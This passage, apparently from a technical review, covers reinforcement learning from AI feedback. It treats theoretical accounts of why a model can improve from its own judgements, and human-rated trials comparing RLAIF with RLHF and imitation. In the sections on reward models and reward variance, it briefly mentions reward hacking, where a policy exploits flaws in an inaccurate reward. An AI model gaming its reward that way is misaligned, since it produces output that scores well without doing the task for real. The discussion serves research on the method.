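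## Theory: when a model can learn from a model's judgements

The judge and the policy can be the same model with different prompts. It is puzzling that this works, because a model that can recognize the better of two summaries might be expected to write the better one in the first place. Its scores also bring in no outside information. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information that the data didn't already contain.

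The usual explanation for why a model can learn from a model's judgements is that recognizing good text and writing it are separate abilities, and a model can be better at one than the other. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes self-improvement as bringing a model's behaviour into line with its own evaluations. One influential explanation of why the abilities differ concerns what a model encodes but doesn't use, and another concerns how hard it is to search for a good text.

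### Writing and judging as directions

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the *latent value hypothesis*, which holds that a model encodes what people value by learning to predict internet text, but makes little use of this information when it writes. Under this hypothesis, an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leads the model to use the information in its judgements, and training on those judgements leads it to use the information in its writing.

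As a language model processes an input $x$ and a text $y$, it represents them as a long list of numbers, the vector $h(x,y)$. Young assumes that quality, writing and judgement all depend on this vector through an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of a given length, the inner product is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The three assumptions are:

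$$S(x,y)=\langle h(x,y),\,v^*\rangle+\varepsilon$$

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\langle h(x,y),\,w\rangle+g(x)$$

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\langle h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2),\,v_c\rangle\big)$$

$S$ is the text's true quality (in Young's paper, its safety). Quality increases in the direction $v^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of quality that the vector doesn't capture. Before feedback training, the model is more likely to write texts that lie further along $w$. The term $g(x)$ depends only on the input. When the model judges under an instruction $c$, it favours texts further along $v_c$.

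The third line is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $r=\langle h,v_c\rangle$. The optimal policy multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, which adds $r/\beta$ to its logarithm:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\langle h(x,y),\;w+v_c/\beta\rangle+g'(x)$$

DPO has the same optimum. Training therefore moves the writing direction from $w$ to $w+v_c/\beta$, and a weaker KL penalty (a smaller $\beta$) means a longer step. For short steps, average quality changes by about

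$$\Delta S\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\langle\Sigma v_c,\,v^*\rangle$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ over the texts that the model writes before training. It records how much these texts differ in each direction. If they differ equally in all directions, training helps whenever the angle between $v_c$ and $v^*$ is less than 90°. If they all have the same length, even an excellent judge of length adds nothing.

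Young gives a two-dimensional example with $\beta=1$. The first dimension is quality, so $v^*=(1,0)$. The last column shows how closely the writing direction points toward quality, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Judge's direction $v_c$ | Writing direction | Agreement with $v^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| After training, good instruction | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 |
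| After training, bad instruction | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.70, 1.595) | −0.40 |

Before training, the model has almost no preference for good text over bad. Training with the good instruction strengthens that preference, while training with the bad one leaves the model worse than it was. A bad instruction can look harmless. Young suspects that emphasizing "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might make a model less safe.

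### The loss from an imperfect judge

Even the best instruction can't bring out what the model doesn't encode. Young measures this limit with $\rho$, the correlation between a text's true quality and the part of it that $h$ captures. Suppose a judge picks one of two texts for the same input, and quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_S$. A perfect judge always picks the better text, which on average is $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$ above the mean, or about $0.56\,\sigma_S$. A judge with access only to the captured part gains $\rho$ times as much. The loss is the difference:

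$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $\rho=0.7$ and a standard deviation of 10 points, the perfect judge gains 5.6 points and the imperfect one 3.9, a loss of 1.7. Young presents the formula as an upper limit on RLAIF in general, but the proof covers only a choice between two texts. With 16 texts, the same reasoning gives gains of 17.7 and 12.4 points, so the loss roughly triples to 5.3.

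Young expects $\rho$ to rise with model size, which would fit Lee and colleagues' better results with larger judges. Young doesn't discuss search, but the theory suggests that if a judge sees only one document, a query's distinctiveness belongs to $\varepsilon$, and neither a larger judge nor a reworded instruction can recover it.

### Which assumptions matter

The gain formula doesn't actually need linear directions. For any reward $r$ and any measure of quality $S$, the optimal policy weights each text by $e^{r/\beta}$. Average quality after training is therefore $E[S\,e^{r/\beta}]/E[e^{r/\beta}]$, with both averages taken over the texts that the model wrote before. When $r/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the change in quality becomes

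$$\Delta S\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,r)$$

Young derives a version of this in an appendix. The covariance is positive if higher-scoring texts for the same input tend to be better. The latent value hypothesis is a reason to expect a positive covariance, but it needs its own evidence.

Young reports no new experiments and relies on earlier findings about safety. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, traced refusals in 13 chat models to a single direction, and found that direction even in models without safety training. This is weak evidence that a model also encodes which of two decent summaries is more useful, or which query will find the intended document, because the difference between harmful and harmless text is coarse and comes up often on the internet.

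The hypothesis also assumes part of what it should explain. Young supposes that only a small share $\eta$ of the training text concerns values, so the writing direction has an inner product of about $\eta$ with $v^*$, while the judge's direction has one close to 1. If $\eta$ is 5%, the gap is 0.95. But the value close to 1 is an assumption, and Young has no model of how the wording of an instruction selects a direction. (Strictly, the gap isn't even necessary. By the formula, training helps whenever the covariance is positive, even if the model judges no better than it writes.)

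The approximation fails when training is strong (small $\beta$). In the earlier example, two equally likely summaries have rewards 0.4 apart. With $\beta=0.4$, the formula gives a rise in the better summary's share from 50% to 75%, close to the exact 73%. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives an impossible 150%, while the exact share is 98%.

The covariance can also change as training updates the policy, so a positive covariance at the start guarantees only that the first steps go in the right direction. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model with a small average error can still cause a large loss through reward hacking.

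Some qualities are best in moderation, such as formality or the level of detail. Suppose the ideal summary has 50 words and the model writes 30 on average. A judge that prefers longer summaries helps at first, then does harm once the average passes 50. Young calls this a limitation, because no single direction is always better for such qualities.

### Checking can be easier than writing

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to the difficulty of search. A model writes one token at a time, and finding the complete text to which it assigns the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But calculating the probability of a finished text is easy. Training on the model's own scores, which Huang and colleagues call *sharpening*, does some of the searching in advance.

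Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the log-probability the model gives a text. The optimal policy then raises every old probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. With $\beta=1$, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. In Young's model, this is the special case $v_c=w$, where the judge's direction is the same as the writing direction. Optimizing this score improves quality only if the more likely texts are also better.

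How much sampling this takes depends on *coverage*:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the most likely text for input $x$. If its probability is 1 in 100 for every input, the coefficient is 100; if it is 1 in a million, the coefficient is a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples required grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual texts can sometimes do better, but the proof relies on stronger assumptions about the model.

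In the experiments, models answered questions in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat random sampling for every combination of model and task, but didn't always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning the small model Phi3.5-Mini on its own selected answers raised accuracy over greedy decoding by 19% on MATH, a set of difficult problems, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8k. These are relative gains at the best point in training. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with more samples on GSM8k, because short answers have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. A similar failure seems likely for search queries, where a generic query such as "What are the symptoms of this disease?" is probable because it suits so many documents.

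*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap as the gain in average quality from filtering a model's texts by its own scores. On mathematics, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly all scoring methods, although they could solve some of the problems. When one model judged another, the gain grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the writer's. Repeating the process brought the gap to zero within a few rounds and made the texts less varied. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes such progress as an exponential approach to a limit, which a little outside data may raise by improving the judge.

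Models aren't always better at judging answers than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, but with enough training the gap usually closed. When the researchers changed the facts, the models gave the new answers but accepted both the new and the old ones as correct. As judges, they would have rewarded answers they no longer gave. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgement, which is closest to rating a summary, as a separate case because it has no objective measure. Results from facts and mathematics may therefore not carry over to ordinary writing.

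### Accurate scores that are too close together

A judge can rank texts perfectly and still be a poor source of rewards if it gives them all nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the texts that the policy writes for an input. They prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

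$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the scores lie ten times closer together, their variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6. When every text's reward is close to the average, the gradient that drives learning is close to zero, and the proof shows that it can't recover quickly.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the small model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. They measured true quality with a further reward model in place of human judgement. One of the rewards ranked every pair correctly, but they had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. Quality rose more slowly with this reward than with less accurate ones. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.63, ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly.

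After one pass through the data, the gain in quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own texts. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from so few reward models, but they fit the covariance formula, in which both the spread of the scores and their correctness matter. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because inaccurate rewards led to an earlier plateau and sometimes to reward hacking.

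Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a judge that clearly separates one model's texts may give another model's texts nearly the same score. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which should offset much of the compression but also amplifies noise.

### AI labels as a biased proxy

A modest number of human labels can correct for a judge's bias, which more AI labels don't remove. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the judge label pairs that people have already labelled. They calculate the DPO loss on these pairs with each set of labels, then subtract the difference from the loss on the much larger AI-labelled set. They also reweight the human-labelled pairs if a different model wrote those texts.

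Apart from errors in this reweighting, their bound on the remaining loss of quality has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. The second depends on $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Adding AI labels doesn't change the second part, but halving the disagreement rate reduces it as much as doubling the number of human labels.

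Xia and colleagues tested the correction on judges they had deliberately biased. One favoured longer summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with the target labels in only 63.1% of cases. Training with the correction did better than simply mixing the judges' labels with the target labels. But the target labels for summaries and dialogue came from Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of people, so the experiments show only that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels.

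When a model judges itself, its judgements can replace only a limited share of human labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels required by more than half, no matter how many AI labels are available.

This limit doesn't rule out useful training, because the covariance can be positive even if the judge is biased. Write the judge's score as $S+B$, where $B$ is its bias. The covariance formula then gives

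$$\Delta S\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Cov}(S,B)}{\beta}$$

A bias that is the same for every text written for a given input has no effect. If the bias favours long texts and length is unrelated to quality, the first-order gain in quality stays the same, but the policy's texts get longer. If longer texts are worse, the covariance between $S$ and $B$ is negative and can cancel or reverse the gain.

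### What the formula predicts about the size of gains

None of these works predicts how much RLAIF should improve a particular writing or search task. A rough rule follows, as an inference, from splitting the covariance into its factors:

$$\Delta S\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\;\mathrm{corr}(S,r)\;\sigma_S\;\sigma_r$$

Here $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of quality and of the judge's scores among the texts for one input. The table uses invented numbers, with quality on a 100-point scale and $\beta=0.4$.

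| | $\sigma_S$ | $\sigma_r$ | Correlation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied texts, suitable judge | 10 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 3.0 points |
| Similar texts, suitable judge | 2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.12 points |
| Varied texts, judge of something else | 10 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.5 points |

If the texts vary one-fifth as much, the predicted gain falls by a factor of 25, because the spread of quality and the spread of scores each shrink by a factor of five. A developer can compensate for the narrower spread of scores by lowering $\beta$, but the spread of quality stays narrow.

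By this rule, gains should be small when the outputs are short and formulaic, such as keyword queries. They should also be small when the judge rewards readable prose but the goal is to rank the right document higher.

A developer can check this before training by taking several texts for each of a few hundred inputs and scoring each text with both the judge and the real measure, such as the rank of the right document. The developer has to calculate the covariance between the two scores separately for each input, then average the results. If the developer pools all the texts instead, a judge that gives higher scores to easy documents will look accurate, even if it can't tell a good query from a bad one for the same document.

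## Trials in summarization and dialogue judged by people

The simplest way to test whether AI feedback improves a model's writing is to ask people whether they prefer its texts from before or after the training. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot replies. They trained PaLM 2 XS, using feedback from the much larger PaLM 2 L in the main experiments. Both models are now several generations old, so the trial is better evidence about the method than about how much a developer would gain today.

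For each post or conversation, raters ranked the responses of several policies from best to worst, without ties. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 inputs, and their rankings agreed reasonably well (Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1). A policy's win rate against another is the share of rankings that placed its text higher, so 50% means raters had no overall preference. The last column of the table gives the estimated win rate between texts of equal length.

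| Task | Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| | RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| | RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| | RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS as judge, against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| | Direct RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS as judge, against SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| | RLHF against SFT | 64% | 61% |
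| | RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| | Direct RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS as judge, against SFT | 66% | not given |

On both tasks, raters clearly preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the model without feedback training, and had no significant preference between it and the policy trained on human labels. On a third task, harmless dialogue, raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them, because many replies were equally safe. The harmless rate was 64% for the SFT model, 76% for RLHF and 88% for RLAIF, and RLAIF's lead over RLHF was significant. A refusal also counts as harmless, so these rates don't measure whether the safer replies were useful.

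The trained policies had one small advantage because Lee and colleagues kept only the best version of each. To choose it, they shortlisted four high-reward versions from different points in training, had a language model compare these with the SFT model, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

### Longer summaries and a weak baseline

Length accounts for much of the result on summaries. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the SFT summaries 132, and people tend to favour the longer of two summaries. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then calculated the win rate for summaries of equal length. RLAIF's win rate fell from 71% to 59%, where 50% would be an even split. In helpful dialogue, the same correction lowered the win rate by only two points.

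The correction may remove too much, because a longer summary can be better precisely because it contains more. In one published example, a Reddit user has bought a computer and the user's mother wants it returned. The SFT summary covers only that. The RLAIF summary adds the price, the mother's fear of being cheated, and the fact that some of the money came from a shared family card. A reader could reasonably prefer it for those details. But it also gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr, when the post gives 5,000 for the computer and about 2,000 for a monitor. Raters who rank whole summaries may miss or forgive such a mistake.

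Lee and colleagues compared the summaries side by side and noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details where the RLAIF policy didn't. The RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. In a small blind test on 70 posts, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

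Preference training can exaggerate a feature like length far beyond anything in the data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this with bold headings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, used an average of 5.9 headings per response. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. A judge that slightly prefers longer text could have a similar effect, although the KL penalty and caps on output length limit it.

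On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLAIF nor RLHF improved meaningfully on the SFT model once Lee and colleagues had corrected for length. They mention this only briefly, but it is an important exception to the table above.

The choice of baseline matters as much as length. Raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time. The SFT baseline had learned to imitate those users' summaries, so it was copying writing that the raters didn't rate highly. A baseline trained on better examples would have been harder to beat. For dialogue, the baseline was a general instruction-tuned model, which may be one reason the dialogue win rates are lower.

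### Preferred, but less often satisfactory

A win rate is relative, so it can rise while the number of acceptable answers falls. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found this at the Chinese company Tencent. They started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that they had trained further in Chinese and English and fine-tuned on cleaned GPT answers. ChatGPT then judged responses to 18,500 prompts, reasoning before each verdict and seeing every pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the policy with PPO.

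A team of about 20 people compared the models' answers to 240 new prompts in 12 categories, without knowing which model had written each answer. They also marked each answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preference against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.9% | 50% |
| Basic RLAIF, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
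| Basic RLAIF, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic RLAIF, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| HRLAIF | 65.0% | 56.9% |

With basic RLAIF, most of the wins came from style. When asked the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both the SFT model and the RLAIF policy gave the right total, but the policy also showed how it calculated the tip, and its answer won. Added detail could also introduce errors. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately, so raters marked the answer as unsatisfactory.

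The drop from 62.9% to 58.3% is a difference of only 11 satisfactory answers, from 151 to 140, and might be due to chance. But a real decline is likely, because the rate kept falling as training went on, and the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Li, Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the judge's poor accuracy on some tasks. They checked 500 labels in each main category against human verdicts. ChatGPT agreed with the human verdict in 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than random guessing. Agreement was 57% for a mixed group that included summaries, reasoning and reading comprehension.

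Their remedy, HRLAIF, changes how the AI labels responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT first checks each final answer against a known solution and ranks every correct response above every wrong one. It then compares the reasoning of the correct responses only. The H stands for "hybrid", which refers to the mixture of labelling steps, not to human preference labels. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The policy trained on the new labels gave 156 satisfactory answers, five more than the SFT model it started from. That difference is too small to establish an improvement, but the gain over the 140 from basic RLAIF is more convincing.

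On summarization, both trained policies in this trial had a preference score of only 40% against the SFT model, and with basic RLAIF the number of satisfactory summaries fell from 16 to 14 out of 20. Twenty prompts are too few to overturn the result of Lee and colleagues, but the two studies together suggest that a gain on Reddit posts with a well-tested labelling prompt may not carry over to a mixed set of tasks with a general prompt. Results were better for creative and practical writing, where raters preferred basic RLAIF in 65% of cases and the share of satisfactory answers stayed at 90% after training.

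*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two responses disagreed with a ranking of the same two responses in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. The format of the question can therefore change a trial's conclusion. Neither format measures whether a text works for a purpose that raters don't see. For example, a rater who prefers a summary because it reads well hasn't tested whether it would help a search engine find the post.

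### How good the judge has to be

Replacing the large judge with a small one lowered the judge's agreement with human preferences from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the summaries' win rate over the SFT model fell only from 71% to 68%. The difference in win rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and at equal length the policies trained with the two judges each won 59% of the time.

This is probably because many of the small judge's errors came from its position bias. Averaging over both orders left the labels in those cases close to 50:50, so they had little effect, good or bad, on the reward model. The reward model trained on these labels agreed with people in 66.4% of pairs, somewhat more than the judge itself, although the test sets differed.

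Another experiment by Lee and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. They trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 L that differed only in the labelling prompt. The basic prompt gave 76.1% agreement with people, and a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning gave 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. A two-point gain in agreement therefore made a visible difference, although a 15-point loss had made almost none in the other experiment. However, the reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Neither the judge's agreement with people nor the reward model's accuracy reliably predicted which policy people would prefer.

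Some of this is probably noise between trials. A policy trained with the detailed prompt won 71% of comparisons with the SFT model in the main trial and 67% in this one, so a gap of three or four points between separate trials is weak evidence of a real difference.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, found that Llama-3.3-70B, used as a judge, made more mistakes on summary pairs for which human labellers had recorded lower confidence. A reward model trained in the usual way was also less accurate on these pairs. Leaving them out of training may not solve the problem, because the reward model will later have to distinguish between many texts of similar quality generated by the policy.

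They therefore trained the reward model on easy pairs first. For the easiest pairs, they prompted a language model to write one good response and one bad one, so they knew the label in advance. The next stages paired an ordinary response with a deliberately bad one, then with a deliberately good one. Only the last stage paired two ordinary responses, so the judge had to label only a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4o then compared the final policies with the base models.

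| Win rate on summaries against the base model | Gemma-1-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI labelling | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| Conventional RLAIF | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Curriculum, hard pairs first | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| Curriculum, easy pairs first | 88% | 92% | 95% |

The absolute win rates aren't comparable with the much lower ones of Lee and colleagues. The evaluator was a language model, there was no correction for length, and the policies started from fine-tuned models but were compared with base models, so the win rates may include the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The differences between rows are more informative. Constitutional AI labelling and conventional RLAIF differed only in how the judge produced its labels, and the better procedure raised the win rate by four to six points. Training on the easy pairs first added another five to eight points,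 but training on the same pairs in reverse order gave worse results than conventional RLAIF.

Lin and colleagues also found a milder form of the decline seen at Tencent. Conventional RLAIF lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.4 to 1.6 points in all three models. With the curriculum, the scores stayed level or rose slightly.

### Imitating the judge instead

The main objection to RLAIF is that a developer with a strong model to judge texts could simply have it write some and train the policy to imitate them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) supported this objection with a careful experiment.

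They started from a common practice. Many open models first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then went through preference training with GPT-4 as the judge. Any improvement in the second stage might come from reinforcement learning, or it might come from the arrival of a better model. To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues took the same prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several base models in different ways:

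- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 answers to all the prompts
- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4 as the judge on the other 90%
- fine-tuning on GPT-4 answers to all the prompts
- fine-tuning on GPT-4 answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4 as the judge on the rest

Fine-tuning on a small share of the prompts mattered little, because Llama 7B had improved only slightly when fine-tuned on all of them instead of 10%. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

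When models were first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 answers, AI feedback often raised their win rate by more than ten points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4 answers alone matched or beat that result for every base model. When models had already been fine-tuned on GPT-4 answers, AI feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The design should have favoured RLAIF, since the same model, with the same prompt, judged both the training pairs and the final test.

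Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem. A policy chooses among 100 actions, and its choices centre on the 40th percentile of quality, while a teacher's centre on the 80th. Feedback on pairs of the policy's own choices improves the policy, but the policy rarely tries the best actions, so feedback can rarely reinforce them. Imitating the teacher moves the policy directly to the 80th percentile. The closed form of the optimal policy implies the same limit on learning from feedback.

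The toy problem doesn't fully explain the results, because the base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it trained on preferences between its own responses and 68.5% when it trained on preferences between responses from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own responses and only 47.6% with Mistral's better ones.

The objection applies fairly strongly to the summaries of Lee and colleagues. Their SFT model imitated Reddit users, and PaLM 2 L was probably a better summarizer than most of them. They didn't test a PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on summaries by PaLM 2 L, so the 71% may reflect both reinforcement learning and access to a larger model. The Tencent study is closer to the case in which Sharma and colleagues found little benefit, because its policy had learned from GPT answers before ChatGPT judged it. People modestly preferred the trained policy,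 but it gave fewer satisfactory answers, and both results fit the objection.

But the objection can't explain one of the results in helpful dialogue, where direct RLAIF used the same checkpoint of PaLM 2 XS as both the judge and the starting policy. No stronger model supplied answers or labels during this training, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues give no length-corrected figure for this comparison, though length made little difference to their other dialogue results. The training method may also matter, since their policy kept writing new replies and receiving scores for them, whereas the DPO of Sharma and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs.

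Geng and colleagues provide further evidence that preference training can work without a stronger model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the better response in pairs written by weaker models. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the better responses alone lowered it to 56.1. In another test, they trained the model to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the average rose to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

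These gains are small, but Geng and colleagues also tried the idea at full scale. The developers of Tülu 3, an open chat model, had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score responses from large models. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and always labelled the larger model's response as better. Starting from the same fine-tuned model as Tülu 3, they matched its average score on 11 benchmarks. Labelling by size doesn't always help, however. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on pairs from search models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions take several steps to answer.

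The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title *RLAIF vs. RLHF* might suggest. A model can improve through its own judgements or those of a weak judge, but when a much stronger model is available to write the texts, imitating those texts is the baseline that RLAIF has to beat. Imitation may also be cheaper because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a judge has to process two complete answers for every label, which can cost more than writing one.

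The same reasoning doesn't apply to human feedback. People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write a detailed one, so their choices can reflect a higher standard than the answers they write in a hurry. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why RLHF improves so reliably on fine-tuning with human answers.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues also trained one reward model on both human and AI labels for the same summary dataset. The resulting policy won 71% of comparisons with the SFT model, while the policy trained with human labels alone won 74%. The difference wasn't significant, and raters had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. Pooling the labels leaves the judge's bias in the data, which may be why the extra labels didn't help. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI feedback first, then collecting human preferences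 on the improved policy's outputs, but they didn't test this.

A small model can produce labels as useful as human ones if it is first trained on human preferences. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, then used it to label the rest. Policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on the human labels, and sometimes better. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, labellers with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same result as OPT-125M, and GPT-4 with an ordinary labelling prompt gave a worse one.

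This is useful to anyone who has some human labels and wants more, but it doesn't show that a small model can do without any. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven, because only the small labellers had learned the human preferences in this dataset. A reward model evaluated the results, as did GPT-4 on 100 prompts. Tao and Li found that when the small labeller disagreed with people, nearly half of its choices were better, which suggests that the dataset's human labels are rather noisy.

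*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model already given supervised fine-tuning, on 14 preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data for DPO | Number of pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 |
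| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer, human labels | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF, human labels | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall AI score | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of AI scores for separate qualities | 60,908 | 61.0 |

AI-labelled UltraFeedback was the best dataset by a clear margin. This doesn't prove that AI labels are better, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses. AlpacaFarm allows the closest comparison. Its human-labelled and AI-labelled versions performed about the same, even though the AI version had twice as many labels, and neither improved the model noticeably. How the annotator scored the texts also seems to matter. HelpSteer, whose human annotators rated separate qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, did as well as a dataset 17 times its size.

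Ivison and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model improved the policy only slightly. Using PPO on UltraFeedback, they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, rose from 61.0 to 73.6. The policy's average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the gain in mathematics.

The gains from the best AI labels were also uneven across skills. With DPO on UltraFeedback, scores rose from 44.2 to 52.8 for instruction following and from 56.6 to 69.3 for truthfulness, but barely changed for factual knowledge, from 55.4 to 55.3.

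## One experiment on summaries, document expansion and training data

Text generated for search also has to be distinctive, which none of these trials tested. Dong, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the search company Baidu studied distinctiveness in *Unsupervised Large Language Model Alignment for Information Retrieval via Contrastive Feedback* (2023). The first version of the paper compared their own training method with unaligned models. A 2024 revision added RLAIF, so the paper is one of the few that directly compare RLAIF with unaligned generation in search.

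The comparison covers three uses of generated text: summaries for people to read, document expansion, and synthetic queries for training a dense retriever.

### The same text for several documents

In one of the paper's examples, Flan-T5 wrote the same summary for each of three news reports about a fall in Philippine share prices. After training with the researchers' method, the model also included the reasons each report gave for the fall.

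Generated queries had the same fault. For one weather report, the untrained model wrote "What is the temperature at 9am?", which another report in the collection also answered. Small models often wrote queries like "What is the main idea of this document?", which fits any document.

In training data, such queries train the retriever to give low scores to documents that answer the query. They are mostly harmless but useless in document expansion. For example, "temperature" occurs in nearly every weather report, so BM25 gives the word little weight, and adding it to all the reports doesn't change their order.

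### Group-wise reciprocal rank

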